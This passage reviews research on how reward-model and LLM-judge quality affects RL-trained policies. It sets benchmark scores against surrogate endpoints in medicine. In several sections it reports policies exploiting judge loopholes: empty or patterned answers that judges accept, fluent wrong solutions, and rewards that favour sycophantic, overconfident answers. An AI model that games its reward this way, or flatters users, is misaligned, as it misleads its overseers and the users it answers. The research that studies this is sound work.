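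Mistakes on nearly equal pairs are not always harmful. In a separate test with simulated labels, Yu flipped about a quarter of the labels. The final score on the ordinary landing task barely changed, from 262 to 258, when the flips were concentrated among near ties, but it fell to 70 when they were spread over all pairs. The real judge probably caused problems because so many of the pairs it compared early on were near ties, which left few clear comparisons to learn from.

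This was a small pilot in which the policy controlled a simulated lander and was not a language model. The point about the pairs still applies to language models, because a model that is bad at a task also produces mostly failures, while benchmarks usually pair a failure with a success.

### Twelve verdicts out of 750

Sometimes the errors that matter are in a category too small to affect the judge's average score. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to study what a policy learns from its judge and carries over to new questions. The policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering gave a higher average reward than "I don't know" only if the judge accepted more than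 half of the answers.

The judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the right answer. At the default threshold of 50%, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the judges' thresholds.

One set of test questions was about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Llama could answer 187 of these questions correctly before training. The table gives its results after training on 750 questions from PopQA, a large set of factual questions. Yue and Vance used only the PopQA questions about the best-known subjects. True reward is the training reward recalculated with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

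| Source of the reward | True reward on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, default threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, as lenient as the answer key | 81–82 | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepts 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepts 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |

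With the threshold set so that the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the policy earned about the same true reward as with the default threshold and gave far fewer wrong answers. It also stopped answering questions about 42% of the former-state capitals it knew, even though the usual measures would show an improvement.

Very few verdicts caused the loss. The training questions included 17 about capitals of former states, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. At its strictest threshold, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, for example, but rejected it because the threshold was 98%.

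To test whether these verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections and changed only the 12 verdicts by hand. With a copy as lenient as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when the copy accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. The 12 verdicts make up 1.6% of the 750 training questions, so reversing all of them changes the judge's accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

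The policies also distinguished former states from present-day ones more sharply than the judges did. A judge built on OLMo-2-13B rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. When Llama couldn't say "I don't know", it gave the right capital for about 95% of the refused questions, so it still had the knowledge.

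When the judges' errors were scattered, however, each policy memorised the rewarded mistakes on individual questions. On the training questions, each judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

Combining judges did not help, because they tended to reject the same answers about former states. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers and removed 85% of the category for one policy and 95% for the other. Yue and Vance recommend using the judge to score the untrained policy's most consistent answers before training, and counting rejections separately for each kind of question. They found a second lost category, questions about which country something is in, but their one test for the effect in another kind of task was inconclusive.

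### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Strict judges can make a policy give up good answers, while gullible ones reward bad answers. Some judges of mathematics accept text that contains no mathematics at all, and a policy that discovers this can stop solving problems. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They considered 14 known patterns of empty or irrelevant answers and estimated two quantities for each before training:

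- the judge's false-positive rate, by submitting the pattern as the answer to 471 problems and counting how often the judge accepted it;
- the policy's propensity, by sampling 4,000 answers from the starting policy and counting how often the pattern appeared.

A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded answers of this kind to expect per training step. It equals the rate at which the policy writes the pattern, times the rate at which the judge accepts it, times the number of answers in each step. If each step has 256 answers, a pattern that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern written 0.3% of the time and accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. The policy should exploit the first pattern first, even though the judge is three times as likely to accept the second.

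Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO against seven judges in 36 main runs, and the policy exploited a judge in 12 of them. The table compares predictors by AUROC, the chance that a pattern the policy exploited had a higher predicted risk than one it did not exploit. The AUROC figures come from 24 runs with four of the judges.

| Predictor | AUROC | Runs in which it identified the first exploited pattern |
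|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 | 2 of 12 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.379 | – |

Accuracy predicted how well judges would hold up in training worse than guessing did, because the policies exploited some of the more accurate judges more often. One judge, fine-tuned to verify answers, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the most important exploit patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

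The gap of 0.595 between exposure and accuracy overstates the benefit of knowing the policy. Accuracy is the same for all 14 patterns in a run, so it cannot predict which one a policy would choose. Most of the improvement comes from testing the judge on specific patterns, which alone gives 0.937. Propensity adds only 0.037, though it matters a lot for identifying the first pattern.

Exploitation also depended on the prompts. It happened only on problems that the policy rarely solved. In GRPO with groups of eight, if the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

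$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, roughly its acceptance rates on the hard and easy problems. An empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts therefore changes the policy much more when few other answers in its group receive any reward. A benchmark score for the judge can't reflect this effect, which depends on how difficult the problems are for the policy.

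Lyu and colleagues recorded further predictions before ten more runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs where they had put the two factors in conflict, and in three of the four where a rule blocked one pattern. But exposure predicts only the first pattern. Once that pattern appears in most answers, another that the judge accepts even more readily can replace it.

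The main limitation is that the original policy produced the patterns too rarely to exploit them without help. They appeared in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so the experimenters added them to the policy's fine-tuning data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six conflict runs. Larger policies might also find flaws outside the 14 known patterns, and nobody could calculate an exposure for those in advance.

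### Judge ability and the gap between judge and policy

Policies can exploit a judge by writing fluent solutions that contain a mistake, without any strange text. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether the amount of exploitation depends on the judge's ability or on the gap in ability between judge and policy. Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using 12 combinations of judge and policy. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer.

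The judges accepted more and more of the policies' answers, yet no combination improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. A control experiment that based rewards on the correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy's weaker results were due to the judges. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even with correct rewards.

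The table gives results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of new problems before training. The judge's AUC is the chance that it scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, measured on the starting policies' answers. The next column uses the threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
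|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 99% | 9% |

A static test predicts results well here. Across these seven judges, the Pearson correlation between AUC and the policy's final accuracy is 0.94, calculated from the published figures. But a developer who chose the best judge for its high AUC would have avoided harming the policy without improving it.

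The smaller policy half fooled the 3B judge after about 26 steps, whereas the larger policy took about 90 to half fool the 7B judge. (A judge is half fooled when its false-positive rate has risen halfway from its initial value to 100%.) If the gap in ability protected the judge, the 3B judge should have held out longer, because its lead over its policy was greater. Over all 12 combinations, how far the judge was eventually fooled had a Spearman correlation of −0.69 with its AUC and −0.30 with the gap. That favours the judge's own ability as the explanation, but Wang notes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment doesn't test a judge that is clearly weaker than its policy.

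Wang also looked for a better early warning of judge hacking than AUC. From eight candidates, he chose one that had a correlation of 0.95 with the eventual extent of hacking in the first eight combinations, compared with 0.76 for AUC. He fixed this choice before testing it on three new judges. It ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly. AUC ordered all three correctly, which a random predictor would do one time in six. The test was too small to show which predictor is better, but the chosen candidate's large lead in the first sample did not reappear.

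### When better judges trained better policies

Stronger judges did better in other experiments besides Wang's. In *R-Align*, each 14B judge produced a policy that scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than the one from the 8B judge fine-tuned the same way. Claude Sonnet 5.5, by far the strongest judge that Yue and Vance used, left the former-state capitals intact and gave higher true reward than the Qwen3.5-9B judge at its default threshold in all six combinations of policy and data set.

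Several of the exceptions involve judges fine-tuned for judging: RRM-32B, the mathematics judge with 97.9% accuracy and the immediate judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Such training can raise a judge's accuracy by teaching it shortcuts that work on the answers in its data, and a policy can then exploit those shortcuts. Wang used only general models that had not been trained for judging, and he warns that his AUC result applies only to such judges. Differences in accuracy between judges without fine-tuning for the task may reflect general ability more closely, but none of these studies compared them with fine-tuned judges to test this.

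Wang also measured AUC on the starting policies' own answers to the kind of problem used in training. This avoids the mismatch in Yu's calibration test only at first, because training increases the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The 7B Qwen judge did not change during training, but it accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 47% later.

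## Whether a higher benchmark score causes a better policy

Fine-tuning seems to have raised the accuracy of some judges and made them worse for training. A correlation across finished reward models or judges therefore doesn't settle what happens when a developer changes one of them to get a higher score. People can use such a correlation to support three different claims:

- **Selection:** among existing reward models, one with a higher score will probably train a better policy.
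- **Improvement:** changing a reward model so that its score rises will improve the policies it trains.
- **Alignment:** policies trained with high-scoring reward models behave as people want.

To select a reward model or judge by its benchmark score, a developer only needs scores and outcomes to correlate among the candidates in their own pipeline, for whatever reason. Improving the policy by raising the score also requires that whatever raises the score makes the policy better. To show that the policy is aligned, the outcome measure would also have to cover everything people want from the policy, and the policy would have to be good enough. A correlation can't show that a policy is good enough, because it only compares policies with each other.

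(Improvement can hold where selection fails, because differences between reward models can hide a real effect. But as conclusions from a correlation, each claim needs an assumption that the one before it doesn't.)

### Confounding by the underlying model

The language model from which a developer builds a reward model is an obvious candidate for a confounder, a factor that influences both the benchmark score and the quality of the policy. Malik and colleagues found that larger reward models score higher on RewardBench 2, which they expected because the underlying models are stronger. In the mathematics domain, reward models built from the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 beat those built from 70B Llama and Tülu models, and Qwen's models are strong at mathematics. These strengths could also help a reward model train better policies, including in ways that no benchmark measures.

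In an example with invented numbers, three underlying models each yield two reward models, and one of each pair gets extra training on data that resembles the benchmark.

| Underlying model | Extra training | Benchmark score | Policy's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | No | 60 | 50 |
| 3B | Yes | 66 | 49 |
| 8B | No | 70 | 55 |
| 8B | Yes | 76 | 54 |
| 70B | No | 80 | 60 |
| 70B | Yes | 86 | 59 |

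The Pearson correlation between benchmark scores and results after training is 0.89, and a developer who picks the model with the highest benchmark score gets a policy within one point of the best. Yet the extra training raises the benchmark score by six points every time and makes the policy one point worse.

Developers can change a score only indirectly, by changing the data, the underlying model or the training settings. Each of these may affect the policy differently, so a higher score has no single effect. Malik and colleagues made one such change by flipping labels, which lowered both the benchmark scores and the quality of the policies. This is good evidence that ruining a reward model ruins the policy, but much weaker evidence that better data would help a reward model that already works.

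### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have argued about the same kind of inference for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. For reward models, the benchmark score is the surrogate, the policy's quality is the true outcome, and a change to the reward model is the treatment.

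Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this down into four conditions. The treatment affects the outcome, it affects the surrogate, the outcome depends on the surrogate, and the surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The last condition is

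$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

where $T$ is the true outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment. A correlation between benchmark scores and policy results bears only on whether the outcome depends on the surrogate.

For reward models, the equation means that two models with the same score train equally good policies on average, however they got that score. The two judges in *R-Align* are a counterexample. They had almost identical accuracy, but one kept improving its policy while the other's policy collapsed.

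The criterion is demanding, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls it conceptually important but of limited practical use. Meeting it also does not prove causation. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the statistical model behind it ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. The underlying language model could be such a common cause.

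Fleming and DeMets (1996) object in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Their best-known example is irregular heartbeats, which are associated with nearly four times the risk of death from heart complications. Encainide, flecainide and a third drug suppressed the irregular beats, and American regulators approved them for severe cases. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took these drugs, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

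The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then took heart-attack patients in whom the drugs did suppress the irregular beats and randomly gave them a drug or a placebo. Although the drugs had improved this surrogate, patients who took encainide or flecainide were more than twice as likely to die. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

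Fleming and DeMets can only speculate about why each surrogate failed, but they think the most important reason is that a treatment can affect the outcome through mechanisms unrelated to the disease, and so to the surrogate. New training data could likewise improve a reward model's ranking accuracy while teaching it to favour bulleted lists, which a policy would then exploit. A treatment can also work without improving the surrogate. In Zhang and colleagues' rubric experiment, the larger judge's verdicts became less accurate with finer ratings, but the policies trained with it usually got better.

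### Comparing effects across trials

Even a strong correlation between benchmark score and policy quality doesn't guarantee that raising the score improves the policy. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a treatment can improve a surrogate and worsen the outcome even if the two are perfectly correlated among treated patients and among untreated ones. Suppose that reward models trained on data set A produce policies whose quality is always 0.8 times the benchmark score, while for data set B it is always 0.7 times the score. The correlation is 1 within each group, but a developer who switches from A to B and raises the score from 70 to 75 lowers the policy's quality from 56 to 52.5.

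Researchers can learn more by collecting many trials. Each trial gives two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome, and the researchers check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome:

$$\Delta Y_i = \alpha + \lambda\,\Delta S_i + \text{error}$$

Here $i$ is a trial in medicine, or one change to a reward model. The surrogate is useful if $\lambda$ is clearly positive, $\alpha$ is near zero and the errors are small. In a medical trial, random assignment keeps differences between patients from distorting either effect. An experimenter can do much the same with reward models by changing one thing and repeating the training run with everything else fixed.

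Ivison and colleagues' four reward models allow a very small version of this analysis because they differ only in size and data. The table shows the changes in RewardBench score and in the policy's average after PPO with UltraFeedback prompts.

| Change to the reward model | RewardBench score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback to mixture, 13B | +18.8 | −0.6 |
| UltraFeedback to mixture, 70B | +0.3 | −1.0 |
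| 13B to 70B, UltraFeedback | +12.6 | +0.6 |
| 13B to 70B, mixture | −5.9 | +0.2 |

The score and the policy moved in the same direction in only one of the four cases. Four overlapping comparisons aren't enough to estimate $\lambda$, but the signs are the same with the other set of PPO prompts.

Even medicine seldom has enough trials for this method, and the resulting intervals can be very wide. A relation found with one kind of treatment may also not hold for another. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks and similar events, but hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin lowers cholesterol and raises that rate. Similarly, experiments that improve a reward model's data wouldn't show how using a larger underlying model affects the policy, even if both changes raised the benchmark score equally.

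### Forecasting the effects of edits

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from Nemotron-Cascade's) ran the closest equivalent to such trials. They edited a reward model, trained the same policies with the edited and unedited versions, and compared the results with forecasts they had fixed before the runs.

The edits raised or lowered the reward model's scores for four features of an answer: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of outside resources. Wang and colleagues paired answers with copies that lacked one feature, then shifted the labels on those pairs for or against the feature. They also trained a placebo reward model on the same pairs, with labels that reproduced the original scores. Eight edited reward models had different combinations of higher and lower values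 for the four features. Wang and colleagues used each of these eight models and the placebo to train six starting policies for 200 steps, for 54 runs in total. The policies had 1.7 billion parameters. The average score from two stronger reward models served as the true reward.

The forecast for a feature $f$ is

$$\text{change in } f \approx \kappa \operatorname{Cov}\big(f,\; r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}\big)$$

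The covariance is calculated across the policy's answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. It is positive if the edit raises the reward most for answers with more of the feature. The constant $\kappa$ sets the size of the response. Wang and colleagues needed only 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, scored by both reward models, to calculate the covariance. Replacing $f$ with the true reward gives a forecast of whether the edit will improve the policy.

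The covariance captures side effects that a list of edited features would miss. If answers with many headers also tend to be long, an edit that favours headers can reward length too. Late in training, the covariance explained 84% of the changes in length, while a forecast based only on the changed values of the features explained 7%.

| Forecast | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of change in the four features | 18 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
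| Share of the changes explained (headers, list markers, length) | 81% | 82% |
| Spearman correlation with the order of edits by true reward | 0.89 | −0.77 |

The −0.77 is calculated from the published averages. These results cover six of the eight edits. A rule set beforehand excluded the other two, for which 48% and 30% of answers reached the length limit. The explained shares also use values of $\kappa$ fitted to the same runs, so they somewhat overstate the forecast's accuracy.

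The forecast correctly predicted how policies would write but was backwards about whether they would improve. The edit with the best forecast for true reward lowered the value of headers and raised that of list markers. After about 25 steps it had the largest gain of the six edits, 0.010 standard deviations, but by the end it had the largest loss, 0.220. A short trial run would therefore have misled a developer as badly as the forecast did.

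Wang and colleagues then set 19 numerical criteria for follow-up experiments. The experiments met nine, partly met four, and failed six. The table lists two of the criteria they met and all six they failed.

| Experiment | Criterion fixed before the runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by other reward models | At least 80% of consistent forecasts of direction are right | Met: 7 of 7 |
| Replacement by other reward models | Forecast explains at least half of the changes, with $\kappa$ from the earlier runs | Met: 66% |
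| Replacement by other reward models | Headers rise by at most 1.5 times the forecast | Failed for one of three: 3.49 times |
| Edits with equal spread of rewards | Late order of edits has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the forecast | Failed: the order reversed again |
| Edits with equal spread of rewards | Growth in length falls by at least half for three edits | Failed narrowly: 49% |
| Edits repeated with GRPO | Growth in length is largely unrelated to the spread of rewards | Failed |
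| Equal rise and cut in the value of formatting | True reward falls more after the cut, and falls further as the policy drifts | Failed: larger fall at one of three penalty strengths |
| Equal rise and cut in the value of formatting | Ratio of early responses is within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast | Failed: 0.44 to 0.61 of the forecast ratio |

The most encouraging results come from replacing the original reward model with each of three others, trained on different data or from another language model. The forecast was correct about the direction and order of their effects on true reward, both early and at step 200. Developers make this kind of change more often than they alter the value of headers, but three replacements are very few.

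Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the reversal only after seeing it. True reward fell most with the edits that moved the policy furthest from its starting point. In the experiment with equal changes to the value of formatting, they recalculated the covariance after 400 steps. When the value of formatting had been cut, the covariance doubled under a strong KL penalty and changed sign under a weaker one. The forecast describes the incentive for the starting policy, but training had changed both the policy and the incentive.

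They also applied the method to 13 earlier edits whose results they already knew. Its ordering of these edits had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 at step 100 for the gap between the reward model's score and true reward, but only 0.40 for true reward itself. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better policy, because the gap also shrinks when the reward model's score falls.

These forecasts use the policy's own answers and the exact change in their rewards, not a benchmark score, and some were still wrong within 200 steps. A benchmark score contains less information about a given policy, so there is little reason to assume that it forecasts the effect of an edit any better. Testing the improvement claim directly would require making many edits like these and comparing how each one changes the benchmark score with how it changes the true reward.

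### When the benchmark becomes a target

A correlation measured before developers try to raise their scores on a benchmark may weaken once they do. In the example with three underlying models, developers would add the extra training only to get a higher score. Once some teams add it, the score partly measures how hard each team tried to raise it, and a worse reward model can score higher than a better one because its team tried harder.

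Selection can raise scores even if nobody trains on similar data. Suppose a team makes 20 equally good versions of a reward model, and their scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring one will score about 1.9 points above the average, but the policies it trains will be no better.

Malik and colleagues report a possible sign of this with the original RewardBench. Scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for leading outside reward models than for models they had trained themselves, and they suggest this may reflect "metric capture" by the first version. Outside developers had had time to aim at the old benchmark but not the new one, while Malik and colleagues say they tuned their own models for downstream performance or trained them to explore.

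There are other explanations. The outside models were top performers, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. They also came from many teams with different data and methods, while Malik and colleagues' models shared a few recipes. A better test would follow the same teams over time and check whether their gains on the old benchmark carry over to the new one and to trained policies.

A reward model's gains may carry over to a new benchmark and still not produce a better policy. In the PPO runs, six reward models that started from the policy's checkpoint were trained on Tülu data, and two were trained on Skywork data, which another team had selected with high benchmark scores in mind. The Skywork models scored about 10 points higher on RewardBench and 9 points higher on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them averaged 2.3 points lower. The reason may be the mismatch between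 the Skywork models' training prompts and the PPO prompts. A new benchmark of the same type would not have revealed the problem.

### Flaws that every reward model shares

A correlation depends only on differences, so adding or subtracting the same amount from every outcome leaves it unchanged:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(S,\,Y-c)=\operatorname{Corr}(S,\,Y)$$

In the earlier table of five reward models, A to E, Pearson's correlation was 0.84. If all five had a flaw that lowered each policy's score by 20 points, the correlation would still be 0.84. A study could therefore find a perfect correlation even if every reward model in it trained a policy too poor to use.

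*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found flaws of this kind in all five reward models it tested, including the one with the highest score on RewardBench 2. One test added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer correctly. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Skywork's 8B model built from Qwen had the lowest rate, and Malik and colleagues' 8B model had a rate of 58%.

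All five reward models also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with those words, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained with any of them has an incentive to sound certain and to agree with the user, though Fein and colleagues didn't train policies to measure how strongly they would learn these behaviours.

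A correlation can reveal differences in a flaw between reward models, but not the part of the flaw they all share. The gap between 24% and 63% could show up, provided the final tests include users who are wrong. Length bias is easier to detect because its direction differs between models. The oldest of the five preferred correct answers to incorrect ones far more often when the correct answers were wordy than when they were concise. Several newer models penalised wordiness so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

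Repairing some of these flaws barely changes a reward model's score on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues found and removed the direction in each reward model's internal numbers that separates hedged answers from direct ones. This greatly reduced the penalty for hedging, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Similar repairs for length and for an answer's position in a list lowered it to 69.3%. A developer guided by the score would have had no reason to make any of these repairs. The preference for answers that agree with mistaken users was harder to remove, because removing it also weakened the preference for answers that agree with users who were right.

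A shared flaw can also affect the measure of true reward. Wang and colleagues used two models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series to measure true reward, and three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested come from the same series. If the measure has the same weakness as the reward model being tested, an edit that teaches a policy to agree with mistaken users could look like an improvement.

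### Harms that an average leaves out

A measured outcome can improve while an unmeasured one gets worse. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, as intended, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. Counting only coronary deaths would have made the treatments look successful. Similarly, a study that measures policies only on mathematics, code and general chat would miss it if training also made them less honest or less safe.

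Averaging a test's results can hide a rare failure, even when the test is suitable. Suppose a policy gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000 and does well on the others. If each dangerous answer scores 0 instead of 100, the policy's average falls by 0.01 points. That is far less than the gap of nearly one point between policies trained with near-identical reward models. A correlation study would rank this policy above a harmless one that scores half a point lower.

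If a policy gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 prompts will contain no dangerous answers. When a test of $n$ prompts finds no failures, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about $3/n$, which is 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure, and they have to be the kinds of prompts that the policy will receive in use.
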